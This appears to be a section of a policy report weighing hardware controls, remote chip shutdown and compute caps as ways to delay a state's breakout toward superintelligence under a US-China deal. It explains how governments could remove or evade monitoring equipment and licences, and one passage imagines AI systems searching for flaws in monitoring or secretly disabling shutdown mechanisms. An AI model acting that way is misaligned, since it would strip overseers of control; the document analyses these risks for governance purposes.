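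All the prototypes that Sarbakysh and Moskvin list since the RAND paper use equipment outside the chip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues favour built-in limits, but they also acknowledge in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a digitally signed permission for a chip to run for a set time or perform a set number of FLOP. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets a new one. The chip does not need an internet connection, since someone can deliver the licence on a physical drive.

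Aguirre argues that AI chips already contain the hardware for a first version of such controls, which he compares to the features that make a stolen phone useless to the thief. Scher and Thiergart think it may be possible to add licences to current chips through firmware, the chip's basic software. But they consider such licences very unlikely to hold against a state, which has far more technical resources than a phone thief, unless there are cameras or seals to reveal tampering.

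It also matters whether a licence is measured in computing time or calendar time. The example's run takes ten million chips 29 days, so a licence for 30 days of full-speed computation could cover all of it if the chips stood idle during the 60-day conversion. A licence that expired 30 days after issue, used or not, would run out halfway through the conversion.

Neither kind of control would slow conversion by a government that could sign its own licences. The controls could delay a breakout only if someone outside that government's control signed the licences, which comes close to giving a rival the power to shut down the hardware.

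### Chips that can only run models

A chip that could not train at all would be the hardest of these to convert, because the state would have to replace it. Making ten million replacements would take almost four months of the world's estimated chip output in 2026, and factories would first have to switch to the right design. This delay alone could provide the 120 extra days in the first table.

Chips designed for inference already exist, but Scher and Thiergart think owners could probably adapt many of them for training without much effort, and they cite an example with Amazon's Inferentia. A few designs perform operations in such a rigid order that training on them may be impractical. Making a chip that stays bad at training is harder still, because developers could invent training methods to suit it.

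New designs also don't restrict the chips that people already own. If the world's stock of ordinary chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year during two years of development, it would reach about 360 million before the first inference-only chip went on sale. The American share could finish the example's run in just over a day. So a government that chose this approach might still need to limit sales of ordinary chips until the new ones were ready.

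### Checking that a data centre only runs models

Inspectors could check that training is not happening instead of making it difficult. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this with network taps, devices that record what goes into and out of each group of chips. Inspectors later rerun a random sample of the recorded calculations to see whether the declared model gives the same answers.

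The taps would not lengthen a breakout, since a government could unplug them, but doing so would alert rivals at once. With ten million chips, rivals would have nearly all of the 89-day breakout to respond, while inspections every 30 days might leave them only 59 days. A rival that needed 75 days would therefore have enough time with the taps, but might not with inspections alone.

Much of the equipment is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that two rivals could both trust to record the traffic. Amodo, in *Network Traffic Hashing*, works on turning that traffic into short digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the records. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, including whether optical signals need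 amplification after a tap splits them and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data centre computations but could probably do so within a few years. Its scheme needs purpose-built equipment in the data centres and a separate computing centre that both sides have checked.

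### How the controls compare

The readiness estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart (2024), except for the last row, which follows Harack and colleagues. The estimates are measured from the start of serious work. The added times are rough judgements based on the examples above.

| Control | What a state would have to undo | Time added to a breakout | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
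| Slow links between pods | Network equipment | Weeks to a few months | Under 2 years | Extra supervision for images and model loading |
| Fixed partners | A lock in every chip | Months or more, unless the lock has a flaw | 2 to 5 years for new, secure chips | Owners cannot regroup chips |
| Expiring licences | Firmware, or control of the signing key | None if the state signs its own | 1 to 3 years on current chips | Renewals, and outages if they fail |
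| Inference-only chips | The chips themselves | Four months or more | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Less flexible chips |
| Taps and sampled checks | Nothing | None, but an earlier alarm | A few years | New equipment and a trusted computing centre |

Slow links and taps look like the best place to start, because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Together they would delay a training run and reveal that conversion had begun. It is doubtful that they could add as much as 120 days against a government that had prepared for years.

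### How long would a retrofit take?

Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chip security good enough to deter secret tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. Owners would then need about four years to replace their old chips with secure ones. MIRI researchers think adding security devices to existing chips could take one to two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. On these estimates, development and replacement would take six to nine years in total, while development and retrofitting would take three to seven.

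The device could be a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case, checks what the chip is doing, and disables it if anyone tampers with the case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Even a case that sometimes failed would help. If opening the cases ruined half of ten million chips, the run would take 58 days instead of 29.

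These estimates are probably now too short for the number of chips involved. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the world's stock of high-performance AI chips was in the low millions and that making enough monitoring sensors for them could take many months to a couple of years. By the estimate given earlier, the stock has since passed 50 million H100-equivalents. Each additional year of 2.6-fold growth would more than double the work, unless new chips came with the sensors already attached.

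### A government is harder to stop than a smuggler

Much of the practical work on chip security is about smuggling, but a government that controls its own data centres is much harder to defend against. Unlike a smuggler, who has to keep the chips hidden and cannot ask the manufacturer for help, a government can openly send engineers into the building, try different attacks on thousands of chips, and order its own companies to cooperate. The United States could demand technical secrets from Nvidia, and China could demand them from Huawei, its largest maker of AI chips.

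The development times from Aarne and colleagues also assume that the state wants to avoid getting caught. A government that has decided on a breakout may accept being caught, so controls that would deter it from cheating secretly might not delay it for long once it acts openly. A deterrence regime needs controls that take a long time to remove even when the work is done openly. Inspectors could test this by giving a team of engineers full access to a small data centre and timing the conversion. Without such tests, no government could safely count on 180 days.

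### Companies still need some chips for training

A regime that tolerates commercial AI has to let companies train models, so some chips must stay free of these controls. A state could start the forbidden training run on the uncontrolled chips on the first day and add the controlled ones once it had converted them. The table assumes ten million H100-equivalents in total.

| Chips free to train | Breakout if converting the rest takes 60 days | Breakout if converting the rest takes 180 days | Time gained |
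|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 days | 209 days | 120 days |
| 1 million | 83 days | 191 days | 108 days |
| 3 million | 71 days | 96 days | 25 days |
| 5 million | 58 days | 58 days | None |

With five million free chips, the state would finish before it needed any of the other chips. The real number may already be close. The five best-supplied laboratories had about 4 million free chips in December 2025 if they divided their compute like the company in Dean and Larsen's example.

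So hardware controls could narrow the cap to chips that are not restricted from training, though they would not remove the need for one. The number of inference chips could then grow with demand, which would spare customers most of the shortage that a cap on all chips would cause. The laboratories would be affected more, since they would have less compute for research. This arrangement resembles the limit on research shares, but a company can drop that limit almost overnight, whereas freeing chips behind slow links would take weeks or months.

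### Work that needs no conversion

Slow links are most useful against pretraining, the long first training run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computation goes into making and scoring the attempts. This is inference, which pods can do almost as well with slow links as fast ones. If this inference took 80 percent of the computation, a state might need to convert only a fifth of its chips, and the thousand crews would finish in 16 days instead of 78. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and say that their limits may not work against it.

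*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that the prototypes so far would hardly slow this kind of training. It proposes three stricter checks, any one of which would probably make training with current methods impractical:

- Accounting for more than 95 percent of the calculation or memory in each data centre.
- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Cutting the share of output that inspectors cannot explain from about 1 percent to below 0.01 percent.

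Developing new training methods to fit within these checks might take at least a year. The essay first leaves open whether anyone could build such checks at short notice, but a later note says at least some look feasible. The one-year estimate also assumes that AI is not yet doing much of the research. During an intelligence recursion, when rivals would most need the time, automated researchers might find suitable methods much sooner.

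A breakout through automated research would avoid conversion almost entirely. Halving a stock of ten million chips would add 37 days to the 90-day research project in the earlier example, while slower links would add none. A stock cap therefore works better than hardware controls in this case, the reverse of the comparison at the start of the section. If the research had to end in one large training run, the controls could still delay that run, but the state could prepare for it while the research continued.

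Pods can also train small models, and thousands of them could run separate experiments at once. A country could keep looking for better methods this way, so C would go on falling.

Inspectors could try to detect automated research by screening what people ask models to do. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a filter would add less than 10 percent to the cost of inference and take one to two years to develop. It would not need to be very accurate, because a research programme makes so many requests. If a programme made a thousand forbidden requests, a filter that recognised only 1 percent of them would almost certainly catch at least one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that screening works only on chips that inspectors know about, and that inference needs relatively few chips. A government in an open breakout would switch the filter off, so the filter could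 reveal a secret programme but would not slow an open one.

### Back doors and remote shutdown

Anyone who accepts a control inside a chip has to trust the people who can operate it. If a regulator can stop chips by withholding a licence, an enemy who stole the signing key might be able to stop them too, and an ordinary failure could disrupt hospitals and banks. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that back doors and kill switches would be weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market.

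China has particular reason to worry, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, cites estimates that American production in 2026 will equal about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's only 62,000 to 160,000. A rule that bound only American designers would therefore cover nearly all new chips. China's government would hardly accept locks designed by its rival, and it could respond by buying more chips from Huawei, which the rule would not bind.

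Aguirre replies that the controls could report only how much a chip calculates, without access to models or data, and that anyone could inspect the software. This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of shutdown, because licensing works only if chips stop running without a licence. Slow links raise fewer worries because the equipment sits outside the chip, measures only traffic volume and works even if the owner encrypts everything. But equipment outside the chip is also the easiest to remove. Owners therefore tend to have the most reason to distrust the controls that would delay a breakout longest.

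### What Congress is considering

The main American bill on chip security would not slow conversion. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025, aims to stop smuggling to China by verifying where exported chips are. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsored the bill, also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that omits such rules. The draft bans features that could disable a chip without due process, and it leaves remote slowing of chips and detailed usage reports to a later study.

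The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

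Foster's account is plausible. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s based on signal travel time. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, also objects that the industry wants proof at global scale before any deployment, which is impossible to provide. But a working location check is little evidence that a chip could resist a government that had it in a laboratory.

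As of mid-November 2026, Congress was negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill and expected to release the final text in December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already passed their own versions of the defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) examines the text of the act that a House committee approved in March. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and lets it choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived.

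Even a strict version of the act would miss a breakout in which no chip moved. It would not cover chips in the United States, and a Chinese data centre with legally imported chips could pass every location check while it trained a forbidden model. The act could still make stronger controls easier to introduce if the Commerce Department chose electronic checks, which need a secret key inside each chip to prove its identity. Operating licences could use the same key.

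## Can compute be left to grow if a rival can disable it?

An operating licence can delay a breakout only if someone outside the government's control signs it. Under Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese deal, the rival would sign it. Both countries could keep adding chips very quickly, and each could disable any chips the other had added since the deal began. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If it worked, civilian compute would not need a cap to preserve warning time, because a rival could disable the chips before a breakout succeeded.

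### The dry tinder argument

Plan A needs such an arrangement because chips keep accumulating during its slowdown. Tom Davidson, in a July 2026 essay for Forethought, compares them to dry tinder. Countries would nearly halt AI software progress from about 2030, but the world's compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. If its speed instead grew with the square root of compute, as Gan's shrinking response window assumes, it would take 37 days in 2033 and just under four days in 2040.

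Companies would have to publish their research, and the countries in the deal would ban methods they judged too dangerous. These banned methods would accumulate too, and a cheater could adopt them all at once. Davidson adds that more and more companies and countries would have enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first for fear that another was about to.

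How much this matters depends on what would happen without a slowdown. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, and a lack of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, a failed slowdown could cause a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

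*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of Plan A's authors, estimates a 20 percent chance of a great future without a slowdown and 95 percent after ten well-run years of Plan A. It also cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. On these figures the slowdown is worth trying even if every breakdown ends in disaster, because half of 95 percent is more than twice 20 percent. Someone who already sees a 90 percent chance of a good outcome should be much more careful, because for them the slowdown is a bad bet if a breakdown raises the risk of a bad outcome from 10 percent to more than 15 percent.

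### How each country would disable the other's chips

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recommends combining two methods. The technical one is a permission signal. American chips built after the deal would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If the messages stopped, the chips would stop working unless their owner had bypassed the check.

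The other, deliberately crude method is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and for China to build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy their own chips to stop the other country from taking them. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles aimed at data centres outside Washington.

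The sites have to be close to the rival. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, if they were farther away, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, one side would be more likely to keep them, or neither would bother to destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres far from cities, but under MAIM a rival has to find its own way to sabotage them.

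Each country would keep an agreed reserve of compute, called cold storage, that the other could not reach. If the deal broke down, both would fall back on these reserves, leaving them with compute in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

The AI Futures Project accepts these complications because it wants the extra compute. The safest AI designs may be much less efficient than the best ones, and a country whose compute stock is growing can more easily run them. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95 percent for Plan A. Under those caps, regulators can't tell safety research from other research, so they restrict both. These are one author's judgements, and the 95 percent is conditional on the plan going well.

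### From an accusation to a shutdown

In Kokotajlo's example, a company, perhaps a Chinese one, starts developing AI that learns quickly on the job, which could undermine existing safety techniques. The dispute would go through these steps:

1. Outsiders notice. Research data centres publish logs of their work as it happens, so academics, competitors and foreign governments can all raise the alarm.
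2. The Chinese regulator decides whether to stop the company.
3. If it does not, Washington asks Beijing to intervene. In Plan A's own version of this story, the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban the technique.
4. If Beijing refuses, Washington can apply ordinary pressure, such as tariffs or extra trade controls.
5. If Washington is frightened enough, it disables China's new compute. It has to assume that China will do the same in return.

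Kokotajlo expects countries to settle most disputes before the last step, which is destroying compute. An unrelated war, such as one over Taiwan, could also lead to that step, and so could a government's refusal to keep publishing its logs.

These steps suit a dispute over research that takes months or years to become dangerous. A sudden breakout in 2033 might be over in two weeks, before a tariff had any effect, so rivals would have to go almost straight from detecting it to forcing a shutdown.

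### How fast would the response have to be?

A cap keeps breakout time long, while mutual destruction is meant to make response time very short. Breakout time would still fall as compute grew, so a response that was fast enough at first could become too slow. The table shows when this would happen if an intelligence explosion took a year at the start of 2030 and methods did not improve. The second and third columns use Plan A's compute growth as Forethought calculates it, and the last uses a cap of one doubling a year.

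| Time to detect, decide and disable | Plan A's growth, tenfold compute gives fivefold speed | Plan A's growth, square-root returns | One doubling a year, tenfold compute gives fivefold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days | May 2031 | December 2031 | April 2033 |
| 30 days | March 2032 | February 2033 | February 2035 |
| 5 days | October 2033 | August 2038 | November 2038 |
| 1 day | April 2038 | After 2040 | March 2042 |

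A government that could respond in five days instead of 75 would gain more than two years under Plan A's growth. If compute also doubled only once a year, it would gain another five years. So a cap would still be useful even with a fast shutdown, and governments could impose a cap by issuing fewer of Plan A's permits.

The permission signals would have to be frequent. If each signal let a chip run for 30 days, a cheater could keep using the chip for up to 30 days after the rival stopped sending signals. Daily signals would reduce this to a day, but a broken connection could then also stop the chips within a day.

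Davidson doubts that rivals could detect and stop a breakout within days. The country breaking out could use millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its improved models elsewhere just before losing the data centres, which would give it a head start when everyone rebuilt. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, and training AI models worldwide to refuse to look for flaws in the monitoring.

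Kokotajlo thinks public logs would reveal cheating about as fast as anyone could notice it, and much faster than monthly audits would. A reader commenting on the Forethought essay suggests that good enough verification would solve most of Davidson's problems. They may be right about detection, but a government could see the cheating clearly and still hesitate to act.

### Would a government destroy its own data centres too?

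Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers, but Davidson worries most that under mutually assured compute destruction, it could stop the victim from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke out of the regime, China could destroy American compute and lose its own in retaliation, or it could join the race and keep its compute.

China would also fall further behind by carrying out the threat. According to Forethought, in 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but their shares of cold storage would be 80 and 8 percent. China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding if it cheated, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots. Under Plan A, these would be in zones that China could easily attack, and by then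 they would make up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be enormous and thinks they should be, because governments might otherwise destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute. He expects a government to accept them if it believes that a rival is about to disempower it. He describes how the threat could fail. A new American president might accept companies' claims that they could build superintelligence safely, while other governments were worried but not worried enough to wreck their economies. The United States would then let the companies proceed despite the threat. Kokotajlo considers even this better than the present course, since the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

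That is a reasonable defence of Plan A, but it doesn't help a deterrence regime much. A simple condition shows the problem. Let p be the probability that a breakout is real and will succeed unless the rival acts, L the rival's loss if it succeeds, and K the cost of disabling everyone's compute. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > K

If K is a fifth of L, a government should act once it is 20 percent sure. If the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that K is three fifths of L, it needs to be 60 percent sure. So the threat would become less believable as AI spread through the economy, and faster breakouts would leave the government less time to become sure.

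As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to catch a mistake.

### False alarms, blackmail and first strikes

The blogger 1a3orn points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that AI has no signal as clear as a missile launch on radar, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. Even a 0.1 percent chance each month of a false alarm that led to destruction would add up to about 11 percent over ten years.

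With permission signals, a mistaken shutdown would do less damage, because a government could start sending the signals again after a few days. But a shutdown that is easy to reverse is also easier to use for blackmail. Kokotajlo is probably right that nobody would destroy all compute over a tariff. A government might still switch off 1 percent of its rival's chips for a week, and the rival would have to decide whether to respond in kind or escalate.

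1a3orn also worries about first strikes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did, China could gain an advantage by crippling both. The cold storage figures suggest that the United States might be tempted too, since its share of the two countries' combined compute would rise from 64 percent to 91 percent. An unstable leader might also trigger the destruction for no strategic reason.

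1a3orn also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point, which would amount to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied that they would welcome a better governance structure, and that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the status quo even if governments had to muddle through each case. 1a3orn answered that a government would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from its main rival. The lack of a dispute procedure looks easier to fix than the dependence on a rival's consent. Negotiators could at least agree on deadlines and neutral experts, but they could not remove that dependence without giving up the shutdown.

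Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a more favourable view from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Buterin notes that two to five powers could each start a global "compute winter", and prefers this to letting a few powers cut off only the people they dislike. This advantage depends on retaliation, because a country that could withhold a few signals without losing any of its own chips would have the selective power that Buterin wants to avoid.

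### Host countries and other powers

The plan also needs countries willing to host these data centres. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard problem if the host is paid well, and adds that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible beforehand.

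Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused. Mongolia might be glad to take part, since it has no AI industry and could ask for a share of the data centres or the right to see what they do. He acknowledges that a host could also destroy the data centres, which makes placing them there a large concession by the owner.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the host countries as convenient locations instead of sovereign states, and that vulnerability does not necessarily create stability. The objection is strong, because a future Mongolian government could demand more money, side with China or refuse to let American staff in. Russia, Mongolia's only neighbour besides China, could also reach the American data centres.

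A third AI power would complicate deterrence further. Davidson imagines that Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop a European breakout alone and would have to trust China to destroy the data centres beyond American reach. China and Europe could also break out together.

Investors might react badly before any of this happened. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects them to dislike putting data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese attack. The reader guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one caused by a decision to dismantle the whole compute supply chain.

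### Old chips and hidden chips

Mutual destruction would cover only the compute that countries added after the deal, so at best it would restore the breakout time they had when the deal began. That time could already be very short, because after two more years of growth at the recent rate, the American stock could finish the worked example's run in little more than a day.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* therefore proposes keeping a smaller, less frightening amount of compute in cold storage. But this amount would be a cap on the compute that survives a breakdown. Negotiators would have to agree on its size, and existing owners would have to give up or expose the rest of their chips.

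Hidden chips would matter more if the reserves were small. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If cold storage equalled the whole pre-deal stock, China's 8 percent share would be sixteen times the hidden 0.5 percent. If it equalled a tenth of that stock, China's share would be 0.8 percent, and the hidden chips would increase its surviving compute by more than 60 percent.

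Growth during the deal would also make inspectors' work harder. To be sure that a cheater was using no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to account for 99 percent of a stock of 10 million, but 99.99 percent if the stock grew to a billion.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a roughly 20 percent risk that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to. Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think this makes any deal hopeless. He argues that anyone who expects a tiny hidden project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to do it within months, and should be even more worried about having no deal.

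### Why not limit chips after all?

80,000 Hours also asked Kokotajlo about Davidson's alternative, in which governments ban new data centres and let software improve. He called it very reasonable, but he prefers to let compute grow because nobody can uninvent a method. He also expects new AI designs to break safety techniques more often than larger versions of existing ones. He acknowledged that if a ban on new data centres broke down, countries would first have to spend time building them. That delay is a large advantage for warning time because it does not depend on a rival's willingness to destroy anything.

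Some people who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project would rely even more on limiting chips. A contributor at Lightcone, whose staff worked on Plan A for months, thinks heavily restricting the supply of compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another reader favoured destroying chips and the factories that make them, an option the MIRI researchers decided against, and estimated that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

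One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous if nobody else had advanced AI. The reader thought spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of finding such a project, and expected other countries to bomb it if it was found. The reader also noted that chips probably wear out after about five years, so a secret project that couldn't replace them would have limited time to succeed.

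## Would rivals agree on a cap and keep to it?

A cap would have to bind two countries with very unequal stocks of AI compute. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States has 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China has about 10 percent. It also reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack at nine to one.

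Chinese estimates can be very different. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering credits China with 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States with 46 percent, according to Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu was probably counting ordinary computers as well as AI chips. On those figures the American advantage is only about two to one, so the two governments might argue about the starting point before negotiating the cap.

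The unit used to set the cap would matter too. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their total performance, because it relies on slower chips. If a treaty froze the number of chips, China could nearly double its compute by replacing its chips with ones of average speed. Washington would therefore want the cap to be set in H100-equivalents, which account for each chip's performance.

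### A freeze, equal ceilings or equal growth

Negotiators could freeze both countries' compute stocks at current levels, set the same ceiling for both, or let both grow at the same rate. The table applies each rule for three years to the estimated American stock of 38 million H100-equivalents and the estimated Chinese stock of 5 million. It uses the worked example's run of 10^28 FLOP, with conversion kept at 60 days and no improvement in methods.

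| Rule | American stock | Chinese stock | American breakout | Chinese breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 38 million | 5 million | 68 days | 115 days |
| Equal ceilings at China's present level | 5 million | 5 million | 115 days | 115 days |
| Equal ceilings at the American level | 38 million | 38 million | 68 days | 68 days |
| Equal growth of 1.5-fold a year | 129 million | 18 million | 62 days | 76 days |
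| No cap, 2.6-fold growth a year | 671 million | 93 million | 60 days | 63 days |

The estimated benefits of a freeze are so uneven that it is hard to see why China would sign. A longer breakout in one country gives the other more time to respond. Compared with no cap, a freeze would give Washington more than seven weeks of extra time against China, but give Beijing only about one week against the United States. It would also keep China's compute stock at a seventh of America's.

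A freeze looks better for China if the threat is automated research. Suppose again that research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, and that a project takes 90 days on ten million chips. A three-year freeze would then preserve 35 days of warning for China about an American project, and 94 days for the United States about a Chinese one. The United States would still gain more, but China's five weeks would at least be worth negotiating for.

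A freeze also depends on who supplies replacement chips. If chips last five years, China would need about a million new H100-equivalents a year to keep its stock constant. The highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is only about 400,000. Other Chinese manufacturers would make some of the rest, but if American export controls stayed in force, China's stock might shrink while the American one did not, so Beijing would probably demand a guaranteed supply.

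Equal ceilings would solve the problem of status, but the United States would have to give up a great deal. At China's present level, it would have to scrap 33 million H100-equivalents, which, with their data centres, cost roughly $1 trillion. At the American level, nobody would have to scrap anything, but the United States would have to accept sevenfold growth in China's stock and would have 47 fewer days to respond. Gan's model also suggests that agreements between closely matched rivals fail sooner.

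Washington could also object, according to Parrack, that China might be able to pool its compute when the United States could not. Equal national ceilings would then favour China. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so a Chinese state project with five million could have more compute than any single American company.

If the United States and China were held to the same growth rate, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same, but the gap would widen from 33 million chips to 111 million in three years. To use its full allowance, China would have to obtain almost 13 million new H100-equivalents, far more than Huawei could supply at its present output. The United States would lose 39 days of response time and China about 5.

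One compromise would let each country add the same number of chips. If both added five million a year, the American advantage would fall from 7:1 to less than 3:1 in three years, without either country scrapping any chips. China's breakout time would fall to 74 days, so the United States would give up nearly six weeks of response time to make the deal acceptable.

### Throttling as a threat

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, a freeze and equal growth would both fail unless China got something else in return. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

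Trade in chips and rented compute is the obvious thing to limit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. In one, Washington strictly controls smuggling and remote access and stops licensing exports of the H200 chip. The ratio of American compute to that available to Chinese firms then doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12. In the other, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies, and the ratio falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 by 2030.

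If the American stock reached about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027, China would have about 17 million at a ratio of 6 and about 8 million at a ratio of 12. The worked example's breakout would take China 77 days in the first case and 95 in the second. The real difference is probably smaller, because Rhodium Group counts compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, which Beijing could not seize for a breakout.

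The threat may soon weaken. Rhodium Group projects a ratio of 17 in 2030 under strict controls if China struggles to expand its own chip production, but only 5 if it succeeds. Opponents of strict controls say the controls would speed up this expansion. If so, Washington would have the most leverage in the next year or two.

A threat also has to be conditional. China gains nothing by agreeing to a cap if the throttling continues anyway, and it has some reason to expect that it will. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. A government that wants to stay ahead will find it hard to promise to lift controls in return for a cap.

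Rented compute might be a better offer to China than chips. Chinese companies could use it to serve customers, but it would add little to the stock Beijing could divert, because an American supplier could cut off access as soon as it suspected a breakout. China would dislike the dependence, especially since it is already trying to manage without American chips.

### Export controls as a one-sided cap

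American export controls already limit China's stock of AI compute without a negotiated cap, and they seem to have had a large effect. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. They think Huawei will improve a lot by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, since the controls restrict its main ways of expanding production.

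The gap is also visible in data centres. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. At that capacity, the campus would take more than seven years to complete the run in the worked example.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but they still limit China's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to China in 2024, and reports that smuggling continued in 2025. Epoch AI still thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

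Export controls look weaker as a bargaining chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they are hard to enforce, that better methods let companies such as DeepSeek manage with less compute, and that success increasingly depends on how fast a country puts AI to use. The point about better methods also counts against a negotiated cap.

Chatham House also criticises the inconsistency of American policy, which seems the more serious problem for a negotiator. In May 2025 Donald Trump scrapped Joe Biden's rule on chip exports. His administration later relaxed controls on the H200 and put a 25 percent tariff on it, while Congress pushed for tighter rules. Rhodium Group reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign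 factories. China could reasonably doubt that any American promise about chips would last a treaty's full term.

Washington would also have to give up more for such a promise than it used to. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production has become the main limit on new compute. This gives the United States more leverage, since buyers have few alternatives, but every chip it sells to China is one an American company cannot have.

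### The case for building faster

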